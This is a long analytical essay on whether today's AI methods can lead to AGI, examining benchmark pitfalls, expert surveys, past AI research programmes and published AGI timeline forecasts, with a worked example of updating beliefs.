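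Bakshi is right that passing a benchmark does not show whether a model has abilities the benchmark leaves out. His further claim, that no single advance could produce AGI, does not follow, because one change to how a model learns could improve several properties that have separate definitions. He also has only one example of general intelligence, the human one, so some of his 23 requirements may be features of people rather than of general intelligence. If a system did everything a capable person can but lacked one of them, the natural conclusion would be that general intelligence does not require it. Nobody has such a system to examine, so readers have to judge particular results.

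The simplest way for a score to mislead is *contamination*, which means that the questions or answers were in the training data. The cleanest check is to write new questions of the same difficulty. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this for a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models' scores hardly changed. Rewording old questions takes less work. Bakshi cites studies of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. In some, GPT-4 matched or beat people on most standard tests, but in another, models did much worse after researchers rephrased the questions to trip them up.

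*Training on similar tasks* is harder to detect. It isn't cheating, since people also practise for exams, but it changes what the score means. A model that does well after playing 10,000 generated puzzle games has shown that it can learn that kind of game with a lot of practice, but it may be no better prepared for a new kind of office software. The best evidence that a model can solve unfamiliar problems comes from a test whose format nobody knew when the model finished training, so the first scores on a new benchmark deserve more attention than later ones.

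The help a harness gives a model ranges from memory to outright answers. Astra's adapter supplied memory. In another ARC Prize experiment, Astra could also write and run code, and it built maze solvers and planners for individual games, so that score reflects both the model and its tools. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 per cent by reading manuals that a GPT-5.6 agent had written about the same games. This is an interesting way for agents to teach one another, but the score doesn't show whether Gemini could discover the rules itself.

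Cost per task helps to distinguish understanding from brute force. ARC Prize's human testers cost about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra's best run cost $18,817, enough to pay for more than 1,400 human attempts. Prices for a given level of performance usually fall quickly, so a high cost is better evidence of whether a system is useful now than of whether it will be useful later. Low scores can also be expensive, because a player who hasn't understood a game keeps making moves. In the standard harness, Astra cost nearly twice as much with no reasoning as with maximum reasoning for this reason.

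It also matters whether the testers *fixed the test in advance*, because a developer that tries six settings and reports the best will look better than one that tries a single setting. The choice of setting hardly matters for Astra in the adapter, where all six scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent, but in the standard harness their scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent. Informal trials are harder for developers to prepare for but less controlled. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, on his site One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. He could find no public instructions for this. The model worked out how to control the keys and wrote six playable games at the first attempt. No lab could have prepared for that request, but Mollick chose the tasks and judged the results himself. He also asked for a business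 that would earn $20,000 in a year, and a convincing plan does not show that the business would earn that much.

Researchers can also commit to predictions in advance, which is especially useful when they have something to lose. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that AI would need far more actions than people even when it solved a game. Astra proved this wrong within six months, and ARC Prize published the refutation itself. Bakshi has also committed to five predictions, and for each he names a family of benchmarks and the result that would count against him.

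## What expert surveys and past research programmes show

Few people have time to examine all these results, so many rely on what most experts think. The figure they hear most often is that 76 per cent of AI researchers doubt that scaling will lead to AGI. It comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society.

### What the AAAI survey asked

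In March 2025, AAAI published a report by 24 experienced researchers on the future of AI research, accompanied by a survey (AAAI, 2025). According to the report's summary of the answers, 76 per cent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

The survey question was about scaling alone, so the result supports a weaker claim than Live Science's headline, *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*. A researcher who thinks LLMs only need a better memory could answer "unlikely" and still expect an LLM to be the core of the first AGI. The question did not cover whether the current approach would work with additions, or whether the leading labs would reach AGI by some other method.

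*From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports a "relatively broad consensus" that the current paradigm can't reach human-level AGI. But it defines that paradigm as one that produces models with fixed weights, and counts continual learning and much longer working memory as "evolutions" of it. By that definition, Demis Hassabis could agree with the consensus and still expect AGI within three years.

Respondents may also have disagreed about what "current AI approaches" are. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84 per cent thought neural networks alone were insufficient for AGI. Only 76 per cent doubted that scaling current approaches would be enough, though one would expect at least as many, since today's leading models are neural networks. Some may have given a neutral answer, and others may have counted search, code and formal checkers as part of current approaches.

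AAAI invited its entire community to take part, and 475 people did. Of these, 67 per cent gave academia as their main affiliation and 19 per cent corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which themes to answer questions on: about 55 per cent chose reasoning, 36 per cent public perceptions of AI, and 31 per cent embodied AI. The 76 per cent is therefore probably a share of those who chose the AGI questions, although TechSpot and other outlets reported it as a share of all 475. If the share who chose AGI was in the same range as for these themes, between about 150 and 260 people answered.

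Self-selection is a bigger problem than the small number of respondents. Of those who answered the questions on embodied AI, 74 per cent said the subject was at least somewhat relevant to their own research, and 75 per cent agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI. People who choose to answer questions about AGI may likewise have unusually strong views on it.

At least a quarter of the respondents who weren't academics must also have doubted scaling, because academics would account for only 67 of the 76 percentage points even if all of them doubted it. This assumes that those who answered the AGI questions resembled the whole sample.

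The finding on symbolic methods came from respondents' estimates of the minimum percentage of symbolic techniques that human-level reasoning would require. Of those who answered, 61.8 per cent said at least 50 per cent, including 24.8 per cent who said at least 75 per cent. The other 38.2 per cent said 25 per cent or less.

It is unclear what these are percentages of. If an LLM writes a ten-line program, runs it, and reports the answer, the system might be half symbolic measured by steps in the solution, but almost entirely neural measured by computation. Only 37.4 per cent of the same respondents thought a process needs guaranteed correctness to count as reasoning, and 23.7 per cent thought it needs a formal system and a solver. Their answers fit Marcus's modest claim that capable AI will use symbolic tools, but they don't show that most experts want to replace LLMs.

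### What experts favoured in 2009 and 2012

AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) summarises a much smaller survey, of 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI. Most AI researchers avoided the subject at the time, so the attendees were enthusiasts. Respondents were asked which software paradigm the first AGIs would use. They were offered seven, including neural networks, evolutionary learning and a large hand-coded store of knowledge, as well as "integrative" designs that combined several. A strong majority thought integrative designs were more likely to make a critical contribution than any narrower technique.

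Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who ran the survey, has his own integrative design, OpenCog. Neither OpenCog nor any similar system has come close to matching today's LLMs. Supporters of integrative designs could point out that a modern agent also combines several components, such as an LLM, search, saved notes and a code interpreter. But the LLM supplies most of the agent's ability, which is not what the designers of 2009 had in mind.

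Participants also estimated how much sooner AI would reach various milestones with an extra $100 billion of funding (or $1 billion in some cases, because of a typing error). They moved their dates by only a few years, which was reasonable because in 2009 nobody had a method whose performance improved predictably with more money. The four biggest American spenders now invest $100 billion about every seven weeks.

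The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked a similar question in 2012 and 2013, in a survey now available as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). About 170 people answered, from two conferences, a Greek AI association and a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers. They could select any number of approaches that might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence:

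| Approach | Share selecting it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Algorithms taken from brain research | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Systems with a body | 34.9% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |

Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets are the three main ingredients of the current approach. Between 35 and 40 per cent of the experts surveyed selected each one, so they neither dismissed these ingredients nor expected them to dominate. Answers also varied between groups. None of the most cited researchers selected whole brain emulation, but 46 per cent of those from the AGI conference did.

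Nobody can say yet whether either group was wrong about AGI, because cognitive science might still supply what AGI needs. But the favoured approaches were a poor guide to where the next decade's progress would come from. By 2025 the AAAI respondents had seen far more evidence about neural networks, but they too were judging which methods would work before any had been shown to.

### The record of predictions

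A prediction with a date is easier to check than a preference for an approach. These come from both sides:

| Date | Who | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Herbert Simon, a founder of AI | Machines will be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years | Wrong |
| 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton, deep-learning pioneer | AI will outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, so hospitals should stop training them | AI matches them on some scans, but hospitals still need more of them |
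| January 2023 | Bryan Caplan, economist | No AI will get As on nearly all his exams before 2029 | GPT-4 got an A within three months |
| March 2024 | Elon Musk, founder of xAI | AI will probably be smarter than any single person in 2025 | Wrong by any strict standard |
| December 2024 | Gary Marcus | No AGI in 2025 | Right by most definitions |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | AI will write 90 per cent of code within six months | Wrong for the industry, though some programmers were close by early 2026 |

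The enthusiasts in the table expected machines to take over whole jobs too soon, while Caplan was too confident that AI would fail a particular test. Yann LeCun made the same kind of mistake when he said a model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when the table does. Marcus did well by predicting that AGI would not arrive soon, which is a much safer prediction than saying a model will never do something specific.

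But people tend to remember embarrassing predictions, so a list like this can't show which side is usually right. It is better to record many people's forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict the best score AI would reach on MATH, a set of competition problems, a year later. They expected about 13 per cent, and the score was 50 per cent. They were slightly too optimistic about how well image classifiers would resist deliberately misleading pictures.

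The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well experts and skilled amateurs predict events, found a similar pattern. In its 2022 tournament, domain experts gave AI an 8.6 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. "Superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other questions, gave it 2.3 per cent. Experimental LLMs reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert on its current panel is still substantially underestimating progress.

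Simple extrapolation was also too cautious. Applying METR's original doubling time of seven months to o3's 110-minute horizon in spring 2025 would have given a 16-hour horizon in early 2027. Models were already at the edge of METR's 16-hour range by spring 2026.

This is good evidence that experts have been too pessimistic about benchmarks. It doesn't follow that they are too pessimistic about AGI, because developers can train for a benchmark once they know about it, but nobody can train directly for every job. Forecasts about real work have often erred in the opposite direction. The AAAI chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality* describes how social scientists studied ways to help truck drivers who would be displaced by self-driving trucks, based on forecasts that proved far too optimistic.

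Some sceptical predictions are harder to score. According to TechSpot, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who contributed to the AAAI report, told New Scientist in March 2025 that the vast investment in scaling had always seemed misplaced to him, and that the benefits of conventional scaling had plateaued about a year earlier. If he meant larger pretraining runs, he was partly right, since models without long reasoning have improved slowly. But the leading models kept improving much faster because the labs found something other than pretraining to scale.

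The AAAI chapter on perceptions also cites a November 2024 estimate by Gartner, a business-research company, that hype about generative AI had just passed its peak. Hype is hard to measure, so Gartner may have been right, but as a forecast of spending, the estimate would have been badly wrong.

The longest-range sceptical forecast runs until about 2039, so its accuracy is not yet known. In *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019), the Computing Community Consortium set out research goals for American computer scientists and expected AI to be "far from having general intelligent capabilities" even after 20 years of that research. Two of its leaders, Yolanda Gil and Bart Selman, later sat on the AAAI panel, so the roadmap and the panel's report are not entirely independent.

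### Academics, lab staff and founders

Academics have less to gain from the success of LLMs than lab staff do, but they aren't neutral either. Most can't afford to train a leading model, so they would have little to do if they believed scaling was enough. In *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025), Jensen, Danks and colleagues argue for public funding of alternatives, which would go largely to universities like their own. Francesca Rossi, who was AAAI's president when it ran the survey, works at IBM, which Scientific American reports backs neurosymbolic techniques as a path to AGI. That doesn't mean she influenced hundreds of respondents, but many AAAI members have spent their careers on symbolic methods.

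Many academics also have goals other than AGI. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 77 per cent of respondents to the AAAI survey prioritised systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. These respondents may know a great deal about planning, vision or logic without having followed what the newest LLMs can do, but they are well placed to notice when a lab has rediscovered an old method or is repeating an old mistake.

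Academics don't all agree either. Johnson reports that four at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* that AGI has already arrived. One of them, David Danks, also co-wrote *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*. The two positions are compatible, because a person can think that current systems meet some definition of AGI and still expect a different approach to overtake them.

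Lab staff see models months before outsiders do and know which training runs failed. But many own shares whose value depends on investors' belief in rapid progress. People who thought LLMs were a dead end were also less likely to join a lab, so agreement among staff is weaker evidence than it appears.

Founders of rival start-ups, including LeCun, Sutton, Silver, Chollet and Sutskever, have the opposite interest, because an investor has no reason to give $1 billion to a new laboratory if the existing ones already have the right method. However, LeCun was already criticising LLMs while he worked for Meta, which was spending heavily on them. He had little to gain from that criticism, so it is better evidence of what he believes than anything he has said since founding a company.

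Hassabis has said that the current approach to AI may lack one or two big ideas, even though his company has invested heavily in it. A statement against the speaker's interests deserves extra weight because it suggests sincerity, but he could still be wrong about a technology that nobody has built.

### Earlier programmes

Sceptics also appeal to history, because researchers have been confident about other methods before.

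In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, an early neural network, with funding from the US Navy. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to lead to a machine that could walk, talk, see, write and be conscious of its existence, and that the first such machine would cost about $100,000. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. It learned to recognise simple shapes, but with a single layer of adjustable weights it can't learn some very easy rules.

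For example, suppose a perceptron should output "yes" when exactly one of its two inputs is on. With both inputs off, the total is 0, so b can't be negative. With only the first on, w₁ must exceed b, and with only the second on, w₂ must exceed b. Then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2b, and therefore greater than b, so the perceptron wrongly outputs "yes" when both are on.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved many such limits in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Interest and funding, already declining, moved further towards symbolic AI. Researchers knew that a network with more layers could represent the missing rules, but they had no good way to train one. Minsky and Papert suspected, wrongly, that adding layers to perceptrons would be fruitless. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way to train such networks by calculating how much each weight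 in every layer contributed to an error. The 1969 proofs were therefore reliable evidence that the existing machine would fail, but weak evidence about its successors.

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that would reason with logic, use large stores of knowledge and understand ordinary language. It spent more than ¥50 billion, about $400 million. The project produced good research on parallel programming and parallel machines with up to 512 processors that performed logical steps very quickly, but there were few applications and hardly any customers. There were warning signs well before the end, as the project narrowed its goals for language and other human abilities, and ordinary computers improved so fast that specialised logic machines lost most of their advantage.

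DARPA responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over the following decade. It aimed to develop machine intelligence by building three military systems: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a program to help naval commanders manage battles. In 1985 the vehicle followed a road at about 3 kilometres an hour. It later went faster, but shadows and changes in the light still caused errors. From 1987 DARPA's new head of computing cut much of the AI work, which he thought relied on clever programming for particular cases. Speech recognition improved a lot, and a planning tool helped the US military move supplies in the 1991 Gulf War, but the programme did not produce the machine intelligence it had aimed for.

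Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give a computer common sense by writing it down as rules. In 1986 he estimated that the job would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years, and he hoped that Cyc would then know enough to learn by reading. Yuxi Liu, in a 2025 history of the project, puts the total at about $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Cyc found some commercial and government customers, and it inspired Google's Knowledge Graph, which now holds more than 500 billion facts, according to Scientific American. But the number of rules grew to a hundred times Lenat's estimate and Cyc still did not begin to learn for itself in the way he had hoped, which was the sign to watch. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, told the magazine that turning common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea".

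*The return of neural networks.* In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, who were not trying to build AGI, entered a neural network called AlexNet in a competition to name the objects in photographs. They trained AlexNet on 1.2 million pictures in under a week, using two graphics cards that cost about $500 each. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses in 15.3 per cent of cases, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry. Within two years, nearly every leading entrant used similar networks.

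Few specialists in computer vision had expected this, but there had been signs. LeCun's networks had been reading handwritten cheques for banks since the 1990s, and by 2011 neural networks were improving speech recognition and winning smaller image competitions. The basic method was more than 20 years old but had lacked large sets of labelled pictures and cheap chips that could do many calculations at once.

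### Do dominant approaches usually fail?

Jensen and colleagues count three paradigms before the present one: symbolic processing, knowledge-based systems and statistical machine learning. People hailed each paradigm as the start of a new age, and each produced important applications before another replaced it. Jensen and colleagues think researchers find it hard to imagine the end of a dominant paradigm because its promoters emphasise what it can do, most people are busy using it, and its successor often looks obvious only afterwards.

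Jensen's team point out that newer approaches to AI built on the ones they replaced. So even if the current approach is replaced, it won't necessarily have failed. AlphaZero, for example, combined a neural network with search, one of the oldest ideas in AI. A future AGI could contain a transformer in the same way.

The choice of cases also depends on who is choosing. The Fifth Generation, Strategic Computing and Cyc all relied heavily on knowledge or rules that people supplied, so they are closer to one failure than to three separate ones. Perceptrons never dominated AI. Speech recognition and route planning worked so well that most people no longer think of them as AI, and they rarely appear in lists of what AI researchers promised. Someone who grouped the perceptron, backpropagation, AlexNet and the transformer together could instead describe one approach that kept returning with more compute.

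A more basic problem is that if any earlier attempt at AGI had succeeded, nobody would be asking whether today's research will lead to it. The record would therefore contain only failures whether the first success was imminent or impossible.

Laplace's rule of succession is a traditional way to estimate the chance of success from such a record. It assumes that all success rates are equally likely at the start, which gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance after n failures and no successes. Counting the three earlier paradigms as failures gives a chance of 1 in 5. Counting the 45 projects in GCRI's first survey as failures gives 1 in 47, although most of them had neither failed nor finished. The estimate depends almost entirely on what counts as an attempt. The rule also assumes that a one-person project is as likely to succeed as a leading lab.

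Comparing the warning signs is more useful than counting the failures. Cyc's rule count measured what the system contained, and the Fifth Generation's logical steps per second measured how fast its machines ran, but the hoped-for abilities did not follow. LLMs differ in that their scores on thousands of tests have risen along with compute, and hundreds of millions of people use them. But today's models do much better on tidy tests than in ordinary jobs, just as the self-driving vehicle of the 1980s worked best where its engineers controlled the conditions. If scores kept rising while agents remained as unreliable at work as they are now, that would resemble the earlier failures more closely.

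In 1975 or 2005, an observer could have pointed out that neural networks had been around for decades and still did less than competing methods. Neural networks later overtook those methods, so the same argument against neurosymbolic AI or brain-like designs is not decisive, though most approaches that fall out of favour never return.

If the current approach stalls, the labs could switch to another. DeepMind was best known for game-playing agents when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Google merged it with its other main AI laboratory five months later, and the combined group released its Gemini models before the end of 2023. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that long reasoning worked, and DeepSeek, Google, xAI and Anthropic all had their own reasoning models within about six months. In July 2025, Jensen's team named multi-agent AI, in which specialised agents divide up a task, as a possible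 successor to the current paradigm. Anthropic had described a research tool that did this with several copies of Claude a month earlier.

These changes were relatively easy because they reused the same networks, chips and staff. The Fifth Generation's engineers built special logic machines that were of little use for anything else, whereas today's data centres can train nearly any kind of neural network, including a JEPA or an agent that learns from reward. Switching to spiking networks or large symbolic searches would be slower, because much of the labs' hardware is poorly suited to them.

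## How beliefs about the path turn into forecasts of when AGI arrives and who builds it

If the AI labs' current approaches are enough to reach AGI, it will probably arrive sooner, and one of those labs will probably build it. If AGI needs a method that nobody has thought of yet, it will probably come later, and today's data centres may give their owners less of an advantage. Anyone who gives a date for AGI is therefore assuming something about the path, even if they don't say so.

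In the 2020 Biological Anchors model, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a system as capable as a human brain, then projected when a developer could afford that much. The median date was around 2050. Sarma and colleagues object that the model assumes, but doesn't show, that enough compute would produce AGI. Someone who thinks AGI also requires an invention nobody has made yet could accept all the model's figures for chips and budgets and still reject its date.

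### Four published forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, last updated its forecast dates on 16 August 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the views of the institute's standing panel in April and May 2026. The panel's experts include much-cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2023, and Grace and colleagues analysed the answers. Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts.

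| Forecast | What has to exist | Condition | Source of the date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | An "Automated Coder", which the leading company would rather keep than its human programmers; later, an AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Work goes as fast as is technically feasible | Trends in current AI, adjusted by judgement | Automated Coder: one author gives 60% by January 2030 |
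| Forecasting Research Institute | A product that beats 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Most panellists agree before 2100 that it exists | Each panellist's judgement | Median 2050 |
| Grace and colleagues | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Science continues undisrupted | Each respondent's judgement | 50% by 2047 |
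| Metaculus | One system that passes a fixed list of tests, including a robotics task | None | Each user's judgement | Median October 2032 |

None of the four requires AGI to come from a particular method. The AI Futures Project comes closest, because it extrapolates from the progress of today's systems. The other three combine answers from people with different views of the path.

The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives an overall chance of roughly 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050, and it doesn't pass 50 per cent until about 2057. These figures are approximate because the medians of separate answers may not be consistent with each other.

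Panellists were also predicting how a vote would turn out, so someone who expects AGI in 2040, followed by five years of argument about whether it has arrived, should answer 2045. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes a similar confusion over an earlier question. The institute had asked how many panellists would later describe AI progress as "rapid", but its report presented the answers as the chance of rapid progress. The institute has since corrected the wording.

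Metaculus has moved furthest. Its median forecast for AGI was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, and the site's own list of questions showed October 2032 in late July. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the definition as too strict because it requires robotics, which an AI could lack and still do most remote jobs, and too loose because it doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific insights. The site's users are also unusually interested in AI. In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, 33 superforecasters using the same definition gave only a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2048.

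### How the AI Futures Project calculates a date

The project's favourite method starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Let u be today's uplift, U the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists, and d the number of months in which u − 1 doubles. The wait is then:

d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for d. So u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The Automated Coder would then arrive around May 2028. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for today's uplift, because a METR study measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. Starting from 1.04 would add almost two years to the forecast.

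Of these numbers, the doubling time has the weakest support. Anthropic's staff put their uplift at 1.25 in one survey and 4 about seven months later, which implies a doubling every two months. But the lower figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the higher one is a geometric mean, and staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. After correcting for an unusually strong model, the project estimates about three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who think progress is slower.

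The formula has no term for an invention that AI still needs. Suppose that 5 per cent of programming work requires something current models lack, such as months of experience with one company's software, and that AI does the rest instantly. Programmers would then work 20 times as fast, which is Kokotajlo's threshold, yet the company still couldn't dismiss them all. If the share were 10 per cent, uplift could never exceed 10. The project's full model excludes this possibility by assuming that AI will eventually do every coding task, because its creators think it unrealistic that some tasks will always need humans. AI may eventually do them all, but someone who expects the current approach to stall, as Sutskever does, would not accept that the present trend leads there.

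Two other methods, one based on METR's time horizons and one on revenue, give similar dates. Kokotajlo finds this encouraging, but the agreement is only modest support because all three methods extrapolate the same underlying trend in capability and the same three people chose the parameters. They admit they may have unconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views.

The forecasters account for doubts about the path mainly by adjusting the model's results at the end. Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035. He thought this overconfident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 per cent. His colleague Eli Lifland also moved his dates later, to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of good training data.

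The project also compares events with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario it published in April 2025. It estimates that real progress has been about 70 to 90 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted. At 75 per cent of the predicted pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent in early 2028. The scenario correctly predicted the spread of coding agents, but it also predicted that China would merge its AI projects under state control, which has not happened. Progress close to the schedule is good evidence about pace, but if AGI requires an invention that no one has made yet, progress could stay close to the schedule until that invention is needed.

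Such forecasts also change quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* shows that nearly all the forecasters it follows moved their dates later during 2025, and that everyone who changed their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

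A forecaster who expects scaling to produce AGI should expect it either soon or much later. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* argues that the growth in compute and research staff behind recent progress will continue until at least 2028. After that, both are likely to grow more slowly. If AGI hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, each further year of scaling would add less to the chance of AGI than a year does now.

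### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the clearest evidence that wording affects forecasts. It asked some participants about tasks and others about occupations, and the date for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. But occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Beliefs about transformers or world models can't explain why it was later.

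Sarma and colleagues give the wrong definition for the 2047 date in part of their review. They describe machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", wording Müller and Bostrom used in 2012 and 2013. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* used a stricter definition, as did the 2023 survey, requiring machines to do every task and at a lower cost than human workers. Respondents might well have given an earlier date for machines that only matched a typical worker.

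Some forecasters are predicting when AI will change the economy, rather than when it will reach a given capability. An economist who expects AI to transform the economy in 2045 can agree with an engineer who expects AGI in 2030, because companies take time to reorganise. Sarma and colleagues note that American manufacturing became more productive only two to four decades after factories began adopting electricity. Software spreads faster, so the delay for AI could be much shorter.

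Definitions don't explain why the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel are so far apart. The project defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a higher standard of skill than the panel's 90th-percentile professional. Yet Halstead's figures imply a date in roughly the early 2030s. He gives the Automated Coder a 60 per cent chance by January 2030, and thinks the remaining step to AGI is quite unlikely to take more than five years if AI also speeds up chip design and production. The panel's price limit, its requirement of a commercial product and the vote would all make its date later, but probably not by 15 or 20 years. Some of the remaining gap comes from the project's assumption that nobody slows development down.

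The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon are easier to compare because everyone was predicting the same measurement. When the survey opened in April 2026, the longest horizon at 80 per cent reliability was 1.5 hours. The median expert gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. The experts' forecast implies a doubling every year and a half to two years, but recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months. By 8 May, before the survey closed, the horizon had reached 3.1 hours, close to the 3.4 hours that the median expert expected for the end of the year.

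So the experts did expect slower progress than the trend suggested, and they had good reason to doubt that the trend would continue for long. But this doesn't show that they thought the method was wrong, because someone can doubt that a steep trend will last without having any view on what will slow it.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether AI will speed up AI research enough to make forecasts of early AGI come true. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers agreed that AI might come to improve itself, but academics were more sceptical than lab staff that explosive growth would follow. The Forecasting Research Institute devoted its survey of November and December 2025 to this mechanism, as described in *What Experts and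 Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A forecaster who rejects the mechanism can still expect today's methods to reach AGI, but a decade later than Kokotajlo forecasts.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to show how to turn beliefs about the path into a date. They are not a recommendation about what to believe. "A new foundation" includes approaches based on symbols, programs or brain-like structure, as well as learning mainly from the world.

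| View of the path | Weight | Chance of AGI by 2035 if the view is right | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling suffices | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.240 |
| A few inventions are missing | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.175 |
| AGI needs a new foundation | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.038 |
| No present method can produce it | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to about 0.45, so the forecaster gives AGI a 45 per cent chance by 2035. None of the four views implies that figure by itself. Two people can disagree widely and still both say 45 per cent, if one puts more weight on scaling and the other has more faith in new methods.

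Suppose that during 2027, agents become twice as likely to complete a full day's office work after developers add only compute. The forecaster thinks the probability of this result was 0.6 if scaling suffices, 0.4 if a few inventions are missing, 0.2 if AGI needs a new foundation, and 0.1 if no present method can produce it. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.18, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.01, which add up to 0.38. Dividing each product by 0.38 gives new weights of about 0.47, 0.37, 0.13 and 0.03. With the same chances as before, the total rises to 58 per cent.

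If agents don't improve that much, the forecaster uses the opposite probabilities, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and the total falls to 37 per cent. She gave the good result a probability of 0.38, so her average forecast after the result is 0.38 × 58 + 0.62 × 37, which is 45 per cent again. Before she sees the result, she can't expect her forecast to rise or fall on average, because if she did, she should already have changed it.

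The change in her forecast depends on how much more probable the result is on one view than on another. If she had halved all four probabilities, the total would still have risen to 58 per cent. A result that every view predicts equally well should not change her forecast, however impressive it looks.

If she lowered the weight on scaling from 0.30 to 0.10 and raised the other weights in proportion, the total would fall from 45 to 35 per cent. Raising it to 0.50 would give 55 per cent. The total also depends on her other estimates. If she kept the original weights but lowered the chance of someone finding the missing inventions by 2035, in the case where a few are missing, from 0.50 to 0.30, the total would be 38 per cent. Readers of a published forecast should therefore ask for these separate estimates as well as the date.

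### Who would be first on each path

If scaling is enough to reach AGI, the leading labs have an advantage in compute, staff and money. If a few inventions are also needed, those labs would still have the models that the inventions must be added to, though an outsider might make the decisive one.

The start-ups have their best chance if AGI needs a new foundation, but most have a long way to go. Transformer reports that Oliver Cameron, whose company Odyssey recently raised $310 million to build world models, calls today's versions "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". World models need far more data, ideally first-person video of ordinary tasks, and some companies pay people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft also have projects on world models or similar generators, so LeCun's general idea could succeed even if his company doesn't.

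In the example, suppose today's leading labs have a 0.85 probability of being first if scaling suffices, 0.70 if a few inventions are missing, and 0.30 if AGI needs a new foundation. These numbers and the chances of arrival between 2036 and 2075 are also invented.

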